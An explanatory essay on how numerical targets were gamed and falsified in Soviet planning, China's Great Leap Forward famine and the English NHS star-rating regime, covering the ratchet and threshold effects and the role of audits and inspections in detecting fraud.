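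The cartoon is still some evidence of the problem, since a Soviet magazine's readers must have known the problem well enough to find it funny. But it doesn't show how common the problem was or how much damage it did. The Tambov factory is a better and more typical example. Its managers made useful equipment, but it was heavier and older than what their customers could have had.

### The scrap plan at the Egorov plant

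Kantorovich's cutting method caused trouble at the Egorov railway-car plant in Leningrad in the late 1940s. In the usual telling, the plant had a target for delivering scrap to steelworks, which melted it down. Better cutting patterns left less scrap, so the plant missed its target. Its superiors also expected further improvement the following year, although an optimal cutting pattern cannot be improved.

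There are at least three versions of the story. In Gardner's, which comes from the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, the method cut scrap by 50 per cent and left the region's steel plants short of it. The party summoned Kantorovich to its Leningrad headquarters for allegedly sabotaging the economy, and the military rescued him because it needed him for the atomic programme. In Nemoskva's version, the plant improved its use of metal by 4 per cent in 1949, nearly lost its bonus for missing its scrap plan, and had to find another 4 per cent the next year. That would have meant using 101 per cent of the metal, and the academy had to certify in writing that this was impossible. Scientific Russia, a popular-science site, also describes the missed scrap plan and the impossible second improvement, but gives no figures and doesn't mention a summons. It reports that Kantorovich spent time in a psychiatric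 hospital until his brother, a psychiatrist, got him out, but it blames this on colleagues who objected to his economics.

The figures may not conflict. If the plant had been using 93 per cent of its metal, a gain of 4 points would have brought it to 97 and cut scrap from 7 per cent of the metal to 3, a fall of a little more than half. Another gain of 4 points would have brought it to 101 per cent. But 7 per cent doesn't quite fit Gardner's description of the earlier amounts of scrap as "tremendous".

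The summons is harder to judge because it appears only in the version that Gardner retells, and a rescue by the atomic programme is the kind of detail people add to improve a story. In all three versions, better cutting left much less scrap and this caused trouble. This is probably true, though the three may all come from what Kantorovich's circle remembered. The missed scrap plan and the demand for a further gain appear only in the two Russian versions, although the demand matches how planners behaved elsewhere.

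The scrap target had a purpose, since steelworks needed scrap and a material balance had to include it. But the officials overlooked that a plant wasting a ton less metal on the same number of railway cars also needs a ton less new steel. A manager watching the affair would have learned that an optimal plan makes every possible improvement at once and leaves none for later. This is the top row of the table above.

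### Whaling by gross weight

Soviet whaling is much better documented than the nails or the scrap. In *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell used formerly secret fleet reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists to reconstruct how the industry worked. Crews that met their target got a bonus of 25 per cent of their pay, and those that beat it by 20 per cent got 60 per cent. Planners often based the next target on the last catch. For the 1961–62 season, the Ministry of Fisheries gave the factory ship *Sovetskaya Rossia* and its catcher boats a target of 128,500 tons, and they took 141,939. The next target was 138,150 tons, and they took 153,985.

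These crews weren't holding back, even though they faced a textbook ratchet. One reason is that the industry calculated bonuses month by month, so a good catch in January didn't protect the bonus for February. The fleets also competed for the largest catch, and because whaling paid so well, a crew member with poor ratings was easy to replace. That fits an experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, which found strong ratchet effects without competition in the labour market and almost none with it. Hunting may have given the crews a further reason not to hold back, since another fleet could catch any whale they spared, whereas a factory can save its spare capacity for next year.

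Soviet whaling fleets distorted their output because their main target was the gross weight of the whales they caught. The ministry ran whaling together with fishing, where the catch weighs about as much as the product. A whaling fleet could get full credit for a blue whale even if it stripped off the blubber and threw the rest away, or towed the whale so far that it arrived rotten. The products that the fleet *Sovetskaya Rossia* listed for 1961–62 weighed about 39,000 tons, just over a quarter of the whales' raw weight. Much of the rest, though not all, was avoidable waste. In 1964 another fleet, *Dalniy Vostok*, reached 116 per cent of its gross target and 333 per cent of its target for the best grade of industrial blubber, but only 81 per cent of its target for edible blubber. It did beat its small target for frozen meat for human consumption. The next year its catcher boats sometimes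 killed whales faster than the factory ship could process them, and more than half of the products could not be frozen.

The plan took no account of how many whales were left, and international rules that did made the plan harder to fulfil. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. The shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales. The whalers lied to foreigners but not to their own planners, who could see the true catch, so this case differs from the invented output figures in the next section.

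State inspectors sailed with the fleets to enforce the rules, but they also received every type of production bonus, including some that the ships' scientists did not. They openly reported that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales *Dalniy Vostok* took in 1966 were caught illegally, and that the fleet still missed its target. In 1968 two telegrams arrived from Moscow at the same time. One said further illegal catches were unacceptable, and the other suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors first enforced the rules strictly, and the catch fell sharply. After instructions from the ministry, they agreed to help the fleet meet the target.

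Plan targets only partly explain the collapse of whale populations. Other nations also hunted whales too hard, and the Commission set its legal limits too high. National prestige mattered too. To mark the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution, Moscow pressed *Dalniy Vostok* for more baleen whales, and the fleet killed 126 protected right whales in a month. But the inspectors state explicitly that crews broke the rules because legal whales would not have fulfilled the plan, which is more direct evidence than most cases of target gaming have.

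### What targets achieved

Despite these faults, the Soviet system industrialised a largely rural country. Between 1928 and 1937, national output doubled in real terms and investment quadrupled, according to figures that Gregory and Harrison cite. Bevan and Hood describe the Soviet target regime as successful at first. They quote Berliner, who wrote of "heroic periods" when many people were selfless enough to give planners correct information, although he thought such periods exceptional.

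Targets arguably suited the early years. When a country has little steel and needs much more, tonnage is a fair proxy for what it needs, and the losses from gaming are small compared with the gains from building new steelworks. Tonnage becomes a much worse measure once the country has plenty of steel and needs the right kinds of tube. People who believe in a plan's purpose may also game it less, at least until they see colleagues fare badly for reporting honestly.

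It is less clear that enterprise targets produced the growth. The archives show that Stalin's Politburo consistently set three figures in the 1930s: the investment budget, grain collections and foreign exchange. It cared less about the physical output in enterprise plans. So much of the growth probably came from forcing resources out of consumption and into dams, blast furnaces and machinery, which a government can do even if its factory managers are hiding a tenth of their capacity.

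Force also did terrible harm, which haggling over targets could limit. Regional party leaders normally fought for lower grain collections. Gregory and Harrison write that Ukraine's leader did not, and that millions starved there in 1932–33 as a result. The famine also had other causes. But a region that understated its harvest might keep enough grain to eat, so it would be odd to count the understatement only as a loss of efficiency.

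### Paying managers to tell the truth

In 1971 the Soviet government began a reform that was meant to reward managers for revealing what they could do. In 1976 Martin Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out why it should succeed in theory, and he called it "a clever innovation". It had three stages:

1. The planners announce a tentative target *y*₀ and a bonus *B*₀ for meeting it.
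2. The enterprise chooses its own target *y*₁. This changes the planned bonus to *B*₁ = *B*₀ + β(*y*₁ − *y*₀).
3. The enterprise produces *y*. If it beats its own target, it receives *B*₁ + α(*y* − *y*₁). If it falls short, it receives *B*₁ − γ(*y*₁ − *y*).

The scheme works if α < β < γ, because a promised ton then earns more than an unpromised one, and failing to deliver a promised ton costs more than the promise earned. Official guidelines set α at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above β.

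For example, a factory might have a tentative target of 100 tons and a bonus of 500 roubles for meeting it, with β = 10, α = 7 and γ = 13. The manager knows the factory can make 110 tons.

| Target the manager chooses | Bonus after producing 110 tons |
|---|---|
| 100 | 500 + 7 × 10 = 570 |
| 110 | 500 + 10 × 10 = 600 |
| 120 | 500 + 10 × 20 − 13 × 10 = 570 |

Honesty pays best. If output is uncertain, raising the chosen target by a ton gains β − α when the factory ends up above it and loses γ − β when it ends up below. The manager should therefore stop where the two balance, which is where

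probability of meeting the target = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With the numbers above, this probability is one half, so the manager picks a target that the factory is as likely to beat as to miss. If the planners raise γ to 22, it rises to 80 per cent and the manager picks a safer target. Planners might well want that for steel or coal, where one shortfall causes many others. Ideally, α, β and γ would reflect what a ton above target, a ton promised in the target and a ton of shortfall are worth to the economy. Weitzman saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set them.

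He also explained why the planners could not simply drop targets and pay for output. Other factories have to know in advance what they will receive, because a shortage of an intermediate good can be a disaster and an unexpected surplus is nearly worthless.

Weitzman's proof assumes the manager cares only about the current period, and he said he left out the ratchet because it was too messy. If the planners use last year's output as this year's tentative target and keep *B*₀ the same, a truthful manager receives *B*₀ plus β times the increase in output since last year. In the sum of these bonuses over the years, the intermediate outputs cancel as before, with β in place of *b*.

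The reform tried to weaken the ratchet by fixing the tentative targets for a whole five-year plan, and Weitzman expected this delay to help considerably. It would for managers who discount the future heavily or expect to move on, but for a manager who stays, it could backfire near the end of the plan. If output in the fifth year sets the tentative targets for the next five, an extra ton in that year earns the manager β once and costs him β five times. If the planners use the five-year average instead, an extra ton in any year raises each of the next five targets by a fifth of a ton, so the later losses cancel the gain, apart from the delay. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger 1977), a comment on Weitzman's article, began the formal analysis of this interaction with a two-period model.

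The delay also depended on planners keeping their word for five years. The instructions contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes when bonuses became too unequal. Weitzman thought it too early to judge the results, and reports at the time suggested that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure. Grigoriadis states flatly in lecture notes that the scheme failed in practice because the planner would choose a higher target in the next period. The notes give little evidence for this, but it is plausible. Planners who learn that a factory can make 110 tons will want to count on 110 tons next time, and a manager who expects this has a reason to report less.

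## False reports that fed the next plan

Soviet managers who could beat their targets had reason to hide it, while those about to miss them had reason to exaggerate their output. Exaggeration could do more damage than hidden capacity, which merely sat idle, because planners promised the nonexistent output to someone who then had to do without it.

Suppose a farming district grows *x* tons of grain and needs *n* tons for food and seed. Its officials report *r* tons. The state believes them and collects what looks like the surplus, *r* − *n*, so the district keeps

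*x* − (*r* − *n*) = *n* − (*r* − *x*).

If the state takes everything a district reports above its needs, the district goes short by the amount it exaggerates. A district that grows 100 tons, needs 80 and reports 120 loses 40 to the state and keeps 60, which is 20 less than it needs. Next year's target then starts from 120 tons. The officials can lie again, probably by more, or admit the truth and expose the first lie.

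### How managers faked their results

Russians called invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) examines two sets of formerly secret records. One summarises 59 of the 160 trials that followed a 1946 decree against the practice. The other covers 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Where the records give a figure, the fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party's cases. Both sets probably over-represent serious cases, so they are a poor guide to the typical fraud.

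Some managers reported a month's plan as fulfilled on time by counting output from the next month. On 31 August 1943, tank factory No. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it didn't finish the work until 15 September. It reported the September plan complete on 2 October and finished it on 15 October. The factory was two weeks late both times, and it could have carried the same delay forward for years as long as the plan didn't rise. Then it won third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they hadn't earned it and complained, which is probably how the fraud was discovered.

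Other managers had no hope of catching up. In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, heating or water, and some had no roof.

The most elaborate schemes were rural and needed the buyer's help. In late 1960 the collective farms of Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, "sold" the state procurement office 2,000 tons of potatoes at 340 roubles a ton, for delivery in the spring. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 roubles. This let the farms report that they had sold their quota and the office report that it had bought and resold potatoes at the planned margin. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, and the industrial towns expecting the potatoes never got them.

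People who falsified reports avoided claiming too much, as the ratchet effect would predict. In the 16 party cases where Harrison could find the figure, the median claim was 100.9 per cent of the plan.

### Why superiors put up with it

A customer who receives no steel knows that the supplier's report is false. Most frauds therefore needed accomplices, and they were easy to find. Buyers kept quiet out of goodwill or because they had a share in the scheme. Local party leaders kept quiet because their own careers depended on the enterprises below them fulfilling their plans. When the Chelyabinsk party leadership learned about the fraud at the tank factory, it told the director to produce the missing 44 per cent of the September plan in five days and did not inform Moscow.

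The party's files in Moscow contain fewer than five proven cases of fraud a year, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Harrison infers that most fraud was small and went unreported. In one calculation, about one minor fraud in a thousand came to light, but that figure depends on assumed values. The general conclusion is better supported, because former Soviet officials consistently told interviewers that small falsifications were normal and large ones dangerous.

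Punishment was erratic. During the 1946–47 campaign the courts handed out long prison terms and four death sentences. Four out of five of the party's own cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and Harrison found no link between the size of a fraud and the penalty. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors were often implicated. Correcting a report was also politically awkward if the manager had lied because the plan was impossible, since it meant admitting that the leadership had made a mistake.

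Harrison even argues that lying could be the lesser evil, because some plans would have done more harm if people had fulfilled them honestly. Harrison's example is a meat campaign in Ryazan province, south-east of Moscow.

### The Ryazan meat campaign

Ryazan province reported 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its quota for 1959 was 51,000. At the end of December 1958 the provincial party pledged 75,000 for 1959. Its leader, Aleksei Larionov, phoned the news to Nikita Khrushchev, and three days later an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to raise the pledge to 150,000. Larionov agreed. In December 1959 the province announced that it had kept its promise.

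Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, used the records of the later investigation to show where the meat came from.

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's own deliveries | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on markets, often in other regions | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted but left on the farms, some of them double-counted or imaginary | 31,200 |
| False receipts, often for meat resold to farms and submitted again | 16,800 |

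True deliveries were 40 per cent of the announced figure. This was still well above the original quota, partly because officials took young cattle that farms needed for later years. Buying meat elsewhere was legal, but it added nothing to the country's supply. It also worked only while few provinces did it, and by then Tula, Kostroma and Gorky were trying to deliver similar multiples of their own plans.

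Khrushchev had picked Ryazan partly because it had reported a tripling of milk yields between 1953 and 1958. Provincial officials later admitted that they had faked milk figures since about 1954. Nobody established how much of the increase was false, but the meat target was based at least partly on false milk figures. The next target, Larionov's pledge of 200,000 tons for 1960, was based on false meat figures. By 1960 the campaign had left the collective farms with almost 350 million roubles of debt.

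Pressure from above doesn't fully explain the scale of the fraud. Kirov province's party leader was just as ambitious and harsher, yet under 1,000 of the province's roughly 97,000 tons in 1959 came from false receipts. Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. Larionov had promoted and protected the same district leaders for years, and close allies of his ran the five districts with the most false receipts. Kirov's leader sacked people so often that few officials would risk lying for one another. Two provinces are too few to establish a general rule, but it is plausible that a stable, loyal team can make false reporting worse.

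Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, just before his dismissal. The leadership kept claiming that Ryazan had delivered twice its quota, although one of the leaders had told a closed meeting that it had not.

### From harvest reports to famine in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and organise its farming into large communes. The state banned private grain stores and grain markets, collected its share after the autumn harvest, and left the communes to feed peasants in communal kitchens with what remained. Peasants couldn't leave to look for food elsewhere. If the state took too much, they had almost nothing to fall back on.

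The famine of 1959 to 1961 was the deadliest in history. The demographer Ansley Coale put the deaths at 16.5 million, Judith Banister at 30 million and the historian Frank Dikötter at 45 million.

Officials exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap Forward, and the central government later blamed local leaders for misleading it into taking too much grain. The totals fit that account. In the 19 provinces studied in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), the harvest fell from 133 million tons in 1957 to 123 million in 1959. The state's share rose from 15 to 24 per cent, so it took about 30 million tons in 1959, up from 20 million in 1957.

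The countryside still had enough grain on average. Meng and colleagues estimate that it kept 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, more than the 1,871 needed for heavy work and healthy child growth. Millions starved because the remaining grain was in the wrong places. Death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that grew more food per head, a pattern that doesn't appear in normal years.

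Since the official harvest figures might be false, the study re-estimated each province's output from weather, land, soil suitability and rural population, using a formula fitted to years outside the Leap. It also checked the deaths without official death records, using the 1990 census, which shows how many people born in each year were still alive in each county. Across 511 counties, the groups born during the famine were smaller where growing conditions were better.

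Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state set its quotas. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so planners projected each region's output from figures two or more years old and fixed its delivery in advance. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons to survive, and the harvest is 20 per cent below normal.

| Tons | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
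| Harvest the planners expect | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery to the state | 106 | 29 | receives 134 |
| Actual harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The most productive region starves even though there is enough food for everyone. The arithmetic is the same as for the district that lied, except that the planners use an outdated forecast instead of a false report. Region A falls 40 tons short of what the planners expected and region B only 27, so A loses more.

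Meng and colleagues compare death rates with the gap between projected and actual output, and estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. They treat the size of the estimate as illustrative. It depends on a reconstruction of what planners expected and can't separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late.

Other proposed causes of the fall in harvests include bad weather, labour diverted to industry and weaker incentives to work. Proposed reasons why the state still took so much grain include priority for the cities, export commitments and ambitious provincial leaders. James Kung and Shuo Chen attribute about 16 per cent of the deaths to the effect of political radicalism on grain collection. Some researchers also blame waste in the communal kitchens.

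The geographical pattern is good evidence that over-collection mattered, because a poor harvest alone should have hit the least productive regions hardest. It is weaker evidence against false reporting, because the same pattern would appear if productive provinces had also exaggerated more. Meng and colleagues found that the more zealous provinces were, if anything, less productive, but they measured zeal by things like political purges and attendance at communal kitchens, not by how much provinces exaggerated. They regard the two explanations as complementary, since past exaggerations that the auditors missed would have raised the planners' forecasts. They did not calculate a separate share for false reports.

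Fixed quotas did remove a village's incentive to lie about that year's harvest, because the state collected the same amount whatever the village reported. For a similar reason, the Soviet reform of 1971 fixed its tentative targets for five years. But a fixed quota also stayed the same when a village truthfully reported that its crop had failed.

### What an independent count could have caught

In Ryazan, outsiders could see the fraud in the figures. On 1 October 1959 the province was 25,000 tons short of its second 51,000 tons. Over the next ten days it reported another 26,300 tons, about nine times its average rate for the year so far. A senior statistician in Moscow grew suspicious and sent two officials to investigate, but Larionov had them recalled. Earlier that year, agriculture ministry inspectors had found deception on 11 state farms, and Larionov and two colleagues had gone to Moscow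 to get the investigation stopped, which it was. Another inspector, who found irregularities in one of the worst districts, lost his job.

The financial records also contained clues. In one district, village shops recorded more than a million roubles of meat sales within three or four days. Aleksei Evtiukhin, a local procurement official, wrote to Khrushchev about it and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district's leader called a meeting to denounce Evtiukhin as a drunkard and collected more than 60 signatures denying the story. In another district, about 60 people signed a letter rejecting a similar warning. A senior Moscow official later said of that letter, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" The signatories were local party officials and farm managers who all depended on the same district leadership, so the number of signatures added little evidence.

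China had fewer people to check the reports, because a political purge in 1957 had sent many of its statisticians for re-education. The formula that Meng and colleagues used could only partly have replaced them. It explains 93 per cent of the variation in output in normal years, but much of that is probably because large provinces produce more than small ones. The formula might have exposed a wildly inflated claim, but it would have missed a harvest that failed because the farmhands were away making steel. Detecting that kind of failure required someone independent to weigh the grain in the communal depots.

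The leaders also had to believe the result. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned them of possible famine, but they didn't reduce that autumn's grain collection. Some of them blamed any shortages on lax enforcement of collective farming. This wasn't entirely unreasonable, because villages had often under-reported their harvests to keep more grain, and leaders in Beijing couldn't easily tell a village that had no grain from one that was hiding it.

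Systematic relief began only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths had occurred. In 1961 the government ended the famine by sending grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves and importing grain. It kept the basic system of fixed quotas but cut its share of the harvest to about 10 per cent by 1965, so that a bad forecast no longer led it to take food that people needed to survive.

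## Targets and gaming in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the government ran the National Health Service (NHS) in England by numerical targets with penalties for failure, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran very similar services without the penalties. Comparing them provides the best measurements of what targets do. The effects of Soviet plan targets can't be measured this way, because there was no similar economy without them. Bevan and Hood called the English regime "targets and terror" and likened it to Soviet planning, although its penalties were much milder, consisting of public embarrassment and the risk of dismissal.

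### Star ratings

Each NHS trust, an organisation running hospitals, ambulances or other services, received a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 measures, but a few "key targets" counted most. For hospital trusts, six of the nine key targets concerned waiting times, and the others covered finances, cleanliness and staff working conditions. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that 12 trusts got no stars in 2001 and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Three-star trusts got public praise and more freedom from central control.

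The government published its waiting targets years ahead. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment was 18 months in March 2001 and fell by three months a year to six months in 2005. By December 2004, no patient was supposed to spend more than four hours in an accident and emergency department (A&E). Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of calls classed as immediately life-threatening within eight minutes.

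Setting the same targets for every trust avoided much of the ratchet effect but not the threshold effect. Under the four-hour emergency target, a hospital got no more credit for treating a patient in one hour than in three hours and 50 minutes.

The four countries ran their health services in much the same way until 1999, when the UK government devolved responsibility for health, and spending then rose quickly in all of them. Wales also had waiting targets, but they were among 104 targets that its trusts faced in 2003–04, and managers believed that failure would bring extra money. Scotland guaranteed treatment within 12 months but published no waiting times for individual hospitals and did not threaten managers' jobs. England's targets, which were backed by publicity and sanctions, can therefore be compared with targets that had little of either.

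### What improved

In 2002, 23 per cent of A&E patients in England spent more than four hours there. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004). The auditors also found that patients were more satisfied, and that many trusts had cut A&E waits while cancelling fewer operations. Some of the improvement came from real changes in how staff worked. Under a scheme called See and Treat, for example, the first practitioner to see a patient with a minor injury could treat and discharge them without involving anyone else.

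Ambulance services allow an unusually clean comparison because all four UK countries adopted the same eight-minute target, though with different deadlines. In 1999–2000, some English services reached only 40 per cent of calls within eight minutes. By 2002–03, once the target counted towards star ratings, the worst reported nearly 70 per cent. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only England met the target and the other countries missed it by wide margins.

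By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for planned treatment. Bevan and Hood put the share of people on waiting lists who had waited that long at 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

These snapshots don't allow for differences that existed before the star ratings. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, therefore compared changes instead of levels:

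effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

The subtraction leaves the effect of the English regime if both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends did not differ significantly in the years before devolution.

| Patients waiting more than | Fall in England relative to Scotland | Compared with the 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 percentage points | about 20% lower |
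| 9 months | 4 percentage points | about 35% lower |
| 12 months | 2 to 3 percentage points | about 60% lower |

These are the more cautious estimates, because Scotland's published lists left people out. Patients who had turned down a date, or whose cases seemed less urgent, could receive a code that removed them from the official count. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the official count was under 79,000. Scotland appeared to have almost nobody waiting over 12 months, but it had missed its own guarantee once the coded patients were included. This suggests that published figures can flatter performance even without the threat of harsh sanctions.

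The effect remained after adjustments for health spending and staff numbers, but it was smaller, especially after the adjustment for staff. Propper and colleagues valued the time saved beyond six months at about £58 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget. They regard this as a lower bound because it excludes shorter waits among people treated within six months.

The study can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions or the publicity. Bevan and Hamblin think publicity mattered a great deal, and cite an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers published quality rankings for some hospitals, gave others their results privately and gave the rest no results. Patients didn't move from the bad hospitals to the good ones, but the publicly ranked hospitals still made significantly greater efforts to improve, because their managers were protecting their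 reputations.

### How trusts gamed the targets

An inspectorate's study found that a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls answered in each successive interval normally declines unevenly as response times get longer. In the suspect trusts, it jumped at eight minutes and dropped just after, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Trusts also had some say over which calls counted, and the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

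Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of A&E patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported this. Some of the gap may come from faulty memories or from patients starting the clock earlier than the hospital did, but 19 points seems a lot to explain that way. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure they could see them within four hours of entering. Others met a separate target, for moving patients from trolleys to beds, by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

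Waiting lists had similar problems. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Besley and colleagues also found some evidence that English hospitals at first reshuffled patients to meet specific targets, which raised the average wait even as the longest waits disappeared.

The most serious documented harm occurred at Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. Tony Wright, who chaired the parliamentary committee that published the evidence, complained in a debate recorded in Hansard (2004) that the press had inflated the number from tens to hundreds and, in *The Sun*,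 to thousands.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had modelled this kind of problem in 1991. In their model, a worker has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another. A strong reward for the measured tasks then draws effort away from the rest, so a weaker reward may be better.

Take an eye clinic with 100 appointments a week, *n* for new patients and *f* for follow-ups. Suppose that one more appointment of either kind is worth 100 points to patients at first, and one point less for each appointment of that kind already given. The best split is 50 and 50, for a total benefit of 7,500 points. Now give a manager who also cares about patients a bonus worth *r* points for each new patient. The manager will add new appointments until

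100 − *n* + *r* = 100 − *f*,

which gives *n* = 50 + *r*/2. With a bonus of 40, the clinic sees 70 new patients and 30 old ones, and the total benefit falls to 7,100.

That assumes the bonus only moves appointments around. If it also makes staff work hard enough to fit in ten more, the clinic sees 75 new patients and 35 follow-up patients, and the benefit rises to 7,575. Patients are better off overall, though follow-up patients still lose. A target can therefore both distort care and improve it. English hospitals were also getting large budget increases in these years, which made it easier to shorten the measured waits while taking less from other care.

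### One figure, four explanations

Bevan and Hood argue that when a target is reported as met, a planner who doesn't know how honest the managers are can't tell which of four things has happened. Performance may be good everywhere, including where it isn't measured. It may be good where it is measured but unacceptably poor elsewhere. Managers may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Or they may have missed the target and hidden this with ambiguous or fabricated data.

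| What has happened | Example | Evidence that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Care is good, including the parts nobody measures | Staff treat minor injuries sooner and other patients lose nothing | Patient surveys, death rates |
| Measured care is good but unmeasured care has suffered | New eye patients get prompt appointments and follow-up patients go blind | Incident forms, follow-up records |
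| The figure is correct but the purpose is lost | A trolley in a hallway becomes a "bed" | A visit to the hallway |
| The trust missed the target and hid it | Staff record a nine-minute response as under eight | The original call records |

Several of these can be true of one hospital at once. The star ratings could also be a poor guide to care they barely measured. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood feared that gaming would spread as honest managers saw gamers rewarded and copied them.

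They concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. Later research answers part of that question in favour of the four-hour target. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman examined all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006 and found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

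In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied patients whose treatment the four-hour target had changed. Many A&E visits ended just before four hours, which earlier researchers had treated as a sign of gaming. Gruber and colleagues used this crowding to measure the target's effect. Without a target, the distribution of waits should be fairly smooth, so the bulge before four hours and the gap after it indicate how many patients left sooner because of the target, and how much sooner. They estimate that the target cut the time affected patients spent in A&E by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave these patients more intensive treatment and admitted more of them to hospital, and their mortality fell by 14 per cent.

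If some hospitals falsified their times, the 21-minute figure may be too high, but deaths are hard to falsify. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* puts the cost at £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained, about what the NHS routinely pays for new treatments. The reason patients survived is less certain. Mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those whose admissions rose most, which suggests that speed mattered. The researchers caution in their VoxEU article that this comparison is not causal.

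This evidence shows that a bulge of cases at the threshold can look like textbook gaming and still include patients whose lives the target saved. It does not excuse the ambulance trusts or the eye hospital.

### Audit, unpredictability and inspection

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game. Their first concern was what they called the "audit hole". About 20 bodies besides the main regulators inspected or assessed parts of the NHS, but nobody systematically checked the data behind the ratings, and ministers who wanted good news had little reason to check it themselves.

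Checking costs money, and the National Audit Office said in 2003 that it would need extra funds to audit government targets, Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reported. Random checks make it cheaper. If a false record brings a manager a gain *G*, and discovery costs the manager *L*, cheating stops paying when

chance of a check × *L* > *G*.

If an auditor checks one record in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter fraud, assuming that a check always exposes it. But heavy penalties also made managers desperate enough to cheat. An audit of A&E records would have found nothing wrong at the eye hospital, whose figures for new patients were accurate.

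Bevan and Hood also suggested leaving managers uncertain about exactly what would be measured and when, and publishing the details afterwards. They compared this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. Their most extreme example was Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of past deaths would have picked him out by 1988. If he had known the threshold that triggered an alarm, he would probably have stayed under it.

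Keeping targets secret also has drawbacks, because targets are partly there to tell staff what to do. Public servants told Wright's committee that targets gave their work a focus, which hidden targets can't provide, and it seems unfair to sack someone over a measure announced afterwards. Planners can often get the benefit of secrecy by measuring all the time instead. At first the waiting-list targets applied only at the end of March, but from 2002–03 the ratings also counted breaches at the end of each of the other months, so there was much less to gain from a burst of activity in spring.

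Bevan and Hood's last proposal was to use site visits. They note that inspectors visiting nursing homes in the United States and Australia almost always get a useful tip from a member of staff. Visits are slow and expensive, and inspectors need to be independent, unlike the Soviet whaling inspectors who shared the crews' bonuses. But a visit is probably the best way to discover bad care that no statistic covers. When Bevan and Hood wrote, however, the government was replacing star ratings with a system that relied more on self-assessment and existing data, and less on site visits.

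The Health Foundation's *On targets* recommends less punishment and more help for hospitals to improve. That would reduce the motive to cheat, but Wales and Scotland had targets with milder penalties in the early 2000s, and their long waits fell much less than England's. Scotland later caught up by strengthening accountability for its targets, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*.

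### The four-hour target in 2026

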